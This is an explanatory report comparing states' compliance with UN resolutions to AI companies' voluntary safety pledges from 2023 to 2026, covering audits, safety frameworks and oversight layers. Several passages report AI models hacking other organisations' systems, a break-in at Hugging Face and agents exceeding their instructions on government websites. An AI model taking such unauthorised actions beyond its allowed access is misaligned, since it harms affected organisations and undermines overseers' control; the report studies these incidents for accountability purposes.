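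The treaty is under review but not legally dead, as Santos explains in *Chagos Islands Deal Review* (2026). Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat its purpose in the meantime, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The article does not require the state to ratify. Opponents in the House of Lords have a bill that would place conditions on any transfer, including a referendum of Chagossians. Parliament has postponed the bill's committee stage until 2027, according to allAfrica's *Chagos* (2026).

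Mauritius now has little influence over the United States, which is holding up the treaty. The Institute for Security Studies argues that Mauritius gave away its leverage over Washington by promising from the start to let the base stay. This criticism is probably too harsh, because Britain would hardly have signed a treaty that closed the base, and threatening to close it would have united Britain and the United States against Mauritius much earlier.

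### Thirty-four votes on Cuba

The General Assembly has been even more persistent about the American embargo on Cuba, which dates from 1960 and is still in place. It has called for an end to the embargo every year since 1992, most recently on 28 October 2026. Each time, it also asks the Secretary-General to report on implementation. The next report is due at the Assembly's next session, according to Xinhua's *UN votes overwhelmingly against U.S. embargo on Cuba* (2026).

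The General Assembly's first vote for an end to the US embargo on Cuba was 59 to 3, with 71 abstentions. According to Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026), support peaked at 191 votes in 2015 and again in 2017. In 2016 the United States abstained. President Barack Obama had restored relations with Cuba and loosened some restrictions. His officials said the embargo had isolated the United States more than Cuba, and the yearly votes may have helped them to make that argument. But American policy has changed with the president much more than with the vote. Trump tightened the restrictions again from 2017, when the Assembly was as close to unanimous as it has ever been.

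No president can end the embargo alone, because Congress wrote it into law in the Helms-Burton Act of 1996. The same act let Americans sue foreign companies that used property Cuba had confiscated. The European Union prohibited its companies from complying and complained to the World Trade Organization, and successive presidents suspended that part of the act until 2019. For more than twenty years, the United States gave way on the part of its policy that its trading partners could retaliate against.

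American diplomats lobbied other governments before the 2026 vote on the US embargo of Cuba, and support for the resolution fell from 165 to 130, with 17 against and 25 abstaining. KSL's *UN condemns US economic embargo of Cuba though more nations sit out* reported that Germany and Italy abstained for the first time and that Morocco voted no. Meanwhile, the Trump administration had largely cut off Cuba's fuel by threatening tariffs on any country that supplied it with oil.

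The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the Assembly that "there is no blockade". He put American sales to Cuba between January and August at over $876 million, as Global Issues reported, and blamed the country's poverty on its government. Cuba's economic policies have done a lot of damage, but his reply doesn't address the Assembly's main complaint, which is that American law also penalises companies from other countries for trading with Cuba. The lobbying suggests that Washington cares somewhat about losing the vote, but not enough to change the policy.

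### Why Britain moved further than the others

Legal force doesn't explain the difference. The United States was bound by a judgment on Nicaragua, and Russia was bound by resolutions it had voted for, while the texts on Chagos and Cuba were advisory. Four cases that weren't chosen at random can't show that advisory texts work better. They do show that making a text binding isn't enough to get a permanent member to obey it, and that an advisory text can still have an effect.

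How difficult it was to comply better explains what each government did. Britain could concede sovereignty over the Chagos and keep the base, its main interest in the islands. Russia would have had to give up shells and missiles in the middle of a war. Reagan would have had to abandon a central part of his foreign policy. Ending the Cuban embargo would cost the United States little economically, but would require a majority in Congress, where opponents of the Cuban government have long been influential.

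Britain also faced a risk that the others did not, because Mauritius took a single advisory opinion to other bodies, each of which could make British control of the Chagos Islands more awkward. The resolutions on Cuba have mostly led only to further resolutions. This suggests that, besides the signatories' own compliance, the effect of an AI declaration may depend on whether a regulator, a court or a large customer adopts its wording and attaches a penalty. If nobody does, repeating the declaration every year will probably achieve about as much as the votes on Cuba have.

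Even so, Britain's willingness to sign was not enough, because it would not act without the United States. An AI company could be in a similar position if it sincerely agreed to slow down or share information but its government or main investor objected.

Russia's record is the most worrying for voluntary commitments. In 2018, an observer could reasonably have concluded from its votes for sanctions on North Korea and the falling number of work permits it issued to North Koreans that it was keeping much of its word. But North Korea had little that Russia needed in those years. Similarly, if a frontier developer has kept a safety pledge only while doing so was easy, its record is weak evidence of what it will do when a competitor is ahead and the pledge would delay its next model.

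## AI companies' pledges to the White House, 2023 and 2026

Frontier developers have a much shorter record than the Security Council. It starts on 21 July 2023, when seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. Researchers who later looked for public evidence of compliance found it for about half of what the companies had promised. In September 2026, six companies signed a shorter pledge at President Donald Trump's White House, with first deadlines at the end of December.

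### What the companies promised in 2023

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. All 16 agreed to essentially the same commitments.

| Commitment | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour |
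| 2. Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about risks |
| 3. Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders |
| 4. Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws |
| 5. Provenance | Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-made audio and images |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish what their models can do, their limits and their safety tests |
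| 7. Societal risks | Support safety research, privacy, child protection and trust and safety teams |
| 8. Society's challenges | Apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and educate the public |

The weights mentioned in the third commitment are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The promises covered only future models superior to those already available, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted at the time. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, describes how this rule changed. The July version applied to models more powerful than any the industry had released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company that lagged behind the leaders could sign and have no obligations until it overtook them. From September,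 the pledge applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

Some of the wording also avoided the main disagreement between the signatories. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted that companies promised to release model weights "only when intended", without saying how they would decide. Meta let anyone download some of its most advanced models, while most of the others thought this too risky. Both sides could accept that wording without changing what they did, much as Israel and the Arab states could both accept resolution 242.

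The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety strongly supported the commitments and hoped they would lead to binding ones. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that legally required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

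### How researchers checked the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. They counted only evidence that the 16 companies had themselves published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, citing a source for each score. The two agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scores are far from arbitrary, but they depend a good deal on judgement. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

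For example, one indicator covered trust and safety teams, which deal with harmful uses of a company's products. The seventh commitment says that companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" but doesn't define "empowering". Wang and colleagues therefore set two requirements. The company had to identify such a team publicly, and its documents had to show that the team had adequate resources, the authority to address risks, or both.

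Only Google and Inflection passed this indicator. Both described trust and safety assessments before a model's launch, and teams with the authority to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI was among the 14 companies that failed. All 30 indicators carry the same weight, so it lost 3.3 percentage points. It failed four other indicators and finished with 25 out of 30, or 83%, the highest score.

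Inflection's pass is a reason for caution, because the documents behind it may describe a team that had already left. Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, nine months before the cut-off for evidence.

### The scores

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
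| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The companies' average score was just over half, though the exact figure varies by an amount too small to matter. It is 54% in the published paper's summary, 53.3% in its results and 52% in an earlier version by Wang and colleagues. The scores in the table average 52.5%. Adobe's score is probably a misprint, because changing it to 50% would make the average 53.3%.

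Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none passed all three indicators. Anthropic was the only one to describe a programme against insider threats. Elsewhere the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual results.

Some of those zeros are a little unfair, because several of the companies mostly don't develop models and had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, gave full marks on watermarking to companies that made no audio or image models. Such a company could get up to four points without watermarking anything, as many as Apple earned on the whole test. The average watermarking score was 92% overall, but 84% among the eight companies that made such models.

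All 16 companies passed the indicator for joining an information-sharing forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the indicator for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the institute test their models. In the UN record, too, parties often complied more readily with the part that required little of them.

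### What the scores measure

A high score means that a company published evidence of doing what it promised. A company that kept its promises without publishing evidence would score low, and the score doesn't measure whether the promised actions had any effect.

A company that kept a promise but disclosed nothing about it scores zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Security teams also have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. The zeros on weight security are therefore weak evidence that 11 companies left their weights unprotected.

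The low scores on rewards for outsiders who find flaws are better evidence of broken promises. The average was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. A company has little reason to keep such a scheme secret, since outsiders can't respond to a reward they haven't heard of. Missing public reports are also better evidence, because failing to publish is itself the breach. By the researchers' criteria, even OpenAI failed to report its flagship model's limitations and appropriate uses.

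The opposite problem is that a company gets full credit for things it would have done anyway. OpenAI had already asked more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised external red-teaming. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which is also how they market the models. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 45% for those that joined that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. If this selection effect explains the gap, the pledge often changed the highest-scoring companies the least.

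A few actions look more like effects of the pledges. Under the second commitment, companies were to set up or join a forum for sharing safety information, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced one, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after signing. They had presumably been planning it already, but the pledge may have sped it up or helped them agree. The August 2024 testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute are probably a better example, because the institute didn't exist when the companies signed the pledges.

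The researchers also scored some pledges generously. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They doubted whether a promise as vague as "protecting children" meant much.

MIT Technology Review found a similar pattern earlier, in July 2024, when it asked the first seven companies what they had done and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less progress on sharing information and reporting to the public.

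### When the administration changed

Trump's return to office in January 2025 tested whether the companies would keep the promises they had made to Biden. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally withdrew the commitments.

In March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed the Biden commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them and would add a section showing where its work matched them. Wang and colleagues later praised an Anthropic page that listed each of the company's promises with what it had done about it, and recommended that all major developers publish something similar.

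Anthropic's reply is mildly encouraging, since the company could have said that the promises had lapsed. But an outside group had to raise the question. The 2023 text assigned no official to monitor the companies, so a new administration could let the commitments fade without cancelling them. By contrast, Russia had to cast a public veto to end the UN panel on North Korea.

### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, and six companies signed a new pledge: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and later reports use that name. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the pledge the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while *AISN #83*, by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is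 Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

The accord followed a series of safety failures. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Mascellino describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

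1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

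The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but the signatories committed to them either way. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) noted that the agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

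Of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, all but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft signed only the earlier commitments. The 2026 text is narrower, with nothing on watermarks or public reporting, but it goes further on outside checks. The companies had promised in 2023 to let outsiders test their models, and they have now promised to let an outsider judge whether their safety controls work and to have the findings reported to board members.

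This only partly fixes the flaw that Wang and colleagues found. They recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's role and open to public verification. The accord sets the same four layers for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for OpenAI. Auditors report their findings to the company's own board, and the companies do not promise to publish them. A repeat of the 2023 audit could confirm that a company had hired an auditor, but probably not what the auditor found.

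### The December deadlines

The accord had no deadlines at first. In October Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter, as *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported. The task force also told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) set out.

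| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it will build, and when |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether it is keeping the accord |

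These pledges are more exact than almost anything in the 2023 text. Whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, for example, is a yes-or-no question. But the accord is still "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have promised to hire auditors, but not that the audits will finish by any particular date, and they only "aim" to hold the board meeting. They also have not fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls must monitor, according to a Chinese account of the same report, 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

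None of the deadlines had passed when Stan reported them on 6 December, so it is too early to judge compliance. The visible progress so far is the accord's task force, which meets the companies, and a timetable that didn't exist in September.

Most of the six will probably meet the December deadlines. Hiring an auditor costs little for companies of this size, and missing a date they agreed to four weeks earlier would be embarrassing. Several already have in place much of what they agreed to in the accord; OpenAI's board, for instance, has had a safety committee since 2024. Compliance in January would therefore be weak evidence that the accord had changed the companies' behaviour. A better test would be whether an auditor's objection ever delays a model that a company wants to release.

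### For and against the accord

Supporters argue that companies can make voluntary pledges while Congress is unable to pass a law. Duball reports that Congress is at an impasse and that Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. Detailed rules can become outdated just as quickly. Voluntary measures also let companies try different ways of meeting the same goal, an advantage that Wang and colleagues recognise.

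The signatories mostly presented the accord as a beginning. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said "this is a start". Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, also called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, sounded more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord in many ways a positive step but said it left questions unanswered.

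Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The unfinished definition of "key areas" supports his argument. A company that chooses and pays its auditor, and decides what the auditor may examine, can comply fully and learn very little from the audit.

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, goes further. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. "Only" is probably too strong, since an honest audit could catch some problems without any of these. But he is right that the accord does nothing about the race, so a company that delays a model because of its auditor may lose customers to one that doesn't.

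On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is a fair argument for the fourth layer, because auditors who report to the board can bypass executives. But OpenAI already had a board safety committee, and it hadn't prevented the problem. OpenAI had also scored highest in the audit of the 2023 commitments. That audit stopped at the end of 2024, so it couldn't have caught later failures. Still, a company's published safety practices are evidently a poor guide to what it will do under pressure to release a model.

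The Trump administration, which sponsored the accord, is unlikely to enforce it. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was hard for outsiders to "get into these models", though the accord he had just announced depends on outside auditors doing something close to that. A government that wants its developers to beat China's has a reason to be lenient with them, much as a permanent member of the Security Council has a reason to be lenient with a state it protects.

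A penalty could still come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers. That might include a company that falsely claimed to be keeping the accord. Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC out when he listed agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. But Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chairman in 2025, is a vice-chair of the task force, so the FTC is at least unlikely to overlook the idea.

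OpenAI already faces a class action in California over a break-in by its models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The accord could affect such lawsuits, although they don't depend on it. If an auditor warned a company about a flaw and the company ignored the warning, the report would be valuable evidence for anyone the flaw later harmed. Companies therefore have an incentive to fix what their auditors find, but also to keep the audits narrow.

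## AI companies' international pledges since Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made pledges to Britain and South Korea, similar to those made earlier to the White House but with a deadline. Four more companies joined later. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published the safety frameworks they had promised. By mid-2026, four leading developers had weakened the hardest part of the pledge, the promise to stop work on a model they could not make safe enough. By then, European and Californian lawmakers had turned parts of the pledge into legal duties.

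### What the companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments have eight numbered paragraphs, which AGORA reproduces. The first four deal with assessing severe risks, setting thresholds for them and, in extreme cases, not developing or deploying a model. In the other four, the companies promise to keep improving these methods, assign staff and resources to them, tell the public how they are carrying them out, and explain what part outsiders play.

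The UK government called the agreement a world first and stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had accepted that, as a last resort, they would not build a model.

The companies also reaffirmed a list of good practices, from red-teaming to working on "the world's greatest challenges". The list closely follows the 2023 White House commitments, so most of the American signatories had already made these promises.

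The deadline was new, and anyone can check whether a company published its framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The companies also agreed that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold.

The promise to stop is much harder to check. Outsiders rarely know what a company's tests of an unreleased model found, and the company may withhold details it considers too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish.

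### Who published a framework

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists the published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The groups below follow that list as it stood at the end of 2025.

| Framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| Published in early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (at first only a draft) |
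| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The pledge required little new of the three companies in the first row. Google DeepMind, for example, had published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. The clearest sign that the pledge changed what companies did is that six others published in the ten days or so before the Paris deadline. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks, and xAI published its draft. Some of them might have written one eventually, but the deadline is by far the simplest explanation for why all six did so almost at once.

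xAI's draft applied only to unspecified future models. The company said it would finish a revised version within three months, missed that date and published it in August 2025.

The Midas Project (2025) graded the 16 original signatories just after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, and gave six of those ten an F. The six were probably IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, the original signatories that METR lists without a full framework. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The grades are a watchdog's opinion, but publication is easy to count, and ten of the 16 had published frameworks on time if xAI's draft is included.

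Companies that missed the deadline for publishing a framework have felt little pressure to catch up. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published one, almost 16 months after the deadline. Neither Britain nor South Korea had any agreed way to penalise them.

Some of these companies have a partial excuse, because the commitments cover only "frontier" models, which match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company that trains no such models could argue that it has nothing to report. This argument might excuse Inflection, which lost most of its staff to Microsoft before the summit. It is less convincing for Mistral and Z.ai, which market their models as rivals to the leading American ones.

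### What the frameworks commit companies to

Publishing a document is the easiest part of the pledge to fulfil. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks, all of which describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine have capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. Nine frameworks set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development.

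At the end of 2025, only six of the 20 signatories (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had published frameworks with thresholds and conditions for stopping both development and deployment. Cohere's framework had none of these three elements. METR proposed such policies in 2023 and has an interest in their success, so its criteria are unlikely to be too strict.

METR recorded whether each element was present. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, also examined how much the companies had committed to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

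These are harsh standards for a young industry, and nobody at Seoul promised to meet them, so a low score is not a breach of the pledge. But a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Immature science can't explain that gap, because at least one company had already committed to each of those practices. The gap was widest in governance, such as who may decide to release a model and who audits that decision, and a company could fix much of that without new research.

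All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. Such wording is hard to reconcile with the promise at Seoul that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies say they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or will take them "as appropriate", which lets a company say it kept its word even if it never pauses.

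Like the audit of the White House pledges, these scores are based on what companies have published rather than what they do. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for slower AI development, had seven outside experts grade companies on a wider range of evidence. In July 2026 they gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D and Mistral an F. The institute says Anthropic has substantially implemented its framework, but bases this on the company's own survey response.

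### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety report. About three weeks later it published a six-page summary, which did not mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework. A fuller report followed at the end of April.

That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It had earlier explained the delay by calling the release experimental.

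The letter had a good case under the spirit of the Seoul pledges but a weaker one under their wording. The companies promised to report their models' capabilities and limits and to be open about how they were assessing risks, but they did not promise to publish the report at the same time as the model. They also left themselves free to decide how far outsiders would take part. Google's defence was not strong either, because within days of the launch anyone with a free account could use the "experimental" model. This exposed the public to any risks it had before Google had described them.

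The most likely reason for the delay is competition. Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI, and waiting for the safety report would have held up the release by several weeks. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, and xAI published its report on Grok 4 more than a month after releasing the model in July. Google published safety documentation for Gemini 3 Pro when it released the model in November 2025. The criticism may have contributed to this change, but the European Union's rules on such models had also taken effect by then.

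### Loosening the promise to stop

Companies have often revised their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026. The Seoul text allows such changes if the company explains them publicly.

Several changes have made the frameworks less demanding. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, it narrowed those rules so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Version 3.0 of its framework, in February 2026, weakened its commitments much more. Anthropic had previously promised to pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. According to the Future of Life Institute, it now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors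 are doing.

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind had warned in February 2025 that it might not follow its own framework unless other developers adopted similar measures.

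The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their promises to pause unilaterally. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained thresholds and both kinds of stopping condition.

Anthropic has a serious argument for the change. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Governments make a similar argument when they refuse to disarm alone.

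The institute's reviewers reply that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom. If every company will stop only when the others do, none of them has a reason to go first. The timing also weakens Anthropic's argument. The companies already had competitors when they made the original promises in 2023 and 2024, and they could have made the same argument against stopping alone then. The main change since then was that their models were approaching the thresholds, so keeping the promise might soon have put them at a disadvantage.

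These revisions probably don't breach the Seoul commitments, at least where the company explained its reasons, as Anthropic did. But the commitments make no exception for what competitors do. A company that released a model above its own threshold because a rival had already done so might comply with its framework but break its pledge to Britain and South Korea. No developer appears to have openly done this yet.

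Other revisions made the frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover risks from manipulation, from models that pursue their own goals and from models it uses only internally. Meta added provisions on losing control of a model, and Anthropic promised outside review of its risk reports. The Future of Life Institute notes that these fuller versions appeared as American and European legal deadlines approached, and the law probably explains them better than a promise whose deadline had already passed. Overall, the companies now describe more risks in more detail, but have left themselves more freedom to proceed despite them.

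### OpenAI pauses training

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its most valuable work, which is hard to reconcile with the view that developers never slow down when they would lose something by it.

The first case began on 7 August, when OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Critical, the highest level in the company's framework, means that a model could create a new kind of severe threat. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

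On 18 August, OpenAI linked its slowdown to this evidence and to one of its models' earlier break-in at Hugging Face in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, and put its largest training run on hold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had also required a new monitoring system for its most capable training runs. The system adds roughly 20% to the computing power they need.

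OpenAI's framework probably influenced this decision. The company had written down a threshold in advance, found that a model might have crossed it, and slowed down before releasing anything. But the Seoul pledge had little to do with this, because OpenAI had first published the framework in December 2023, five months before the summit. The break-in might also have forced a slowdown without the framework. OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on the model responsible, because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The company also announced that it would rewrite the framework, which it said no longer fitted the systems it was building.

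The second pause was broader. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. Hours later it announced that it had paused training its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company was still trying to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The same day, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to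 produce structured safety documentation before continuing this kind of training. On 23 October, Reuters reported that training had resumed, with tighter security and no internet access (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

The incidents are the most obvious explanation for OpenAI's September pause. The company was still reviewing cases in which its agents had exceeded their instructions, and continuing could have led to something much worse. Outside pressure probably mattered too, because lawmakers were calling for a slowdown and OpenAI's president was due at the White House on 29 September to discuss AI safety with President Donald Trump. The pause was consistent with OpenAI's Seoul pledge, but the pledge seems to have had little effect, as there is no sign that it played a part in the decision.

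The pause lasted less than a month, and OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough. Still, it gave up training time and delayed a product while in a close race with other developers. This suggests that a company may stop for a danger it has already seen, but it is weaker evidence of whether one would stop for a danger that its tests only predict, which is what the Seoul promise is for. The August slowdown is better evidence of that, though the Hugging Face break-in makes it an imperfect test.

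### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The Group of Seven (G7) large advanced economies had published their own code for AI developers in October 2023, after discussions that began at their Hiroshima summit. The code recommends 11 actions, including testing for risks, sharing information about incidents and investing in security. At first nobody collected evidence on whether companies followed it.

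In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly richer countries, launched a voluntary reporting scheme. Participating companies answer a questionnaire on seven areas of safety and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers in full but does not audit them. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, many of them Japanese.

The Future of Life Institute found that three of the nine developers in its index, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had submitted substantive reports. Meta, Mistral and xAI had not, although they are based in G7 countries. Neither had Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which are based in China, a country outside the G7.

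The missing reports are weaker evidence of bad faith than the missing Seoul frameworks, because Meta and xAI, which did not report, had not publicly promised to. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had said in advance that they would take part, and they did. The companies that reported were mostly those that already published more about safety, but the scheme is still useful because they all answer the same questions, which makes their answers easier to compare.

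### New Delhi and Dumfries House

Later pledges have been less specific about severe risks. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, leading American and Indian developers agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Indian government announced two commitments. The companies would share anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use AI, to help governments study its effects on jobs and skills, and would improve their testing of models in different languages and cultures. Both are worthwhile, and a company could show that it had kept them, but neither would require it to delay or abandon a dangerous model.

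The Dumfries House Principles are even vaguer. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, in Scotland, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, ran the confidential talks that followed and published ten principles on 4 December. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that under the principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", serve humanity and the environment, and always remain under human control.

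Accounts differ on what the companies agreed to. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites a BBC report that describes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI as signatories. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from these companies and Amazon only as participants who contributed to the principles. The foundation also says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". Helping to draft the principles does not necessarily commit a participant's employer to them, and it is hard to hold anyone to a pledge when it is unclear who signed it.

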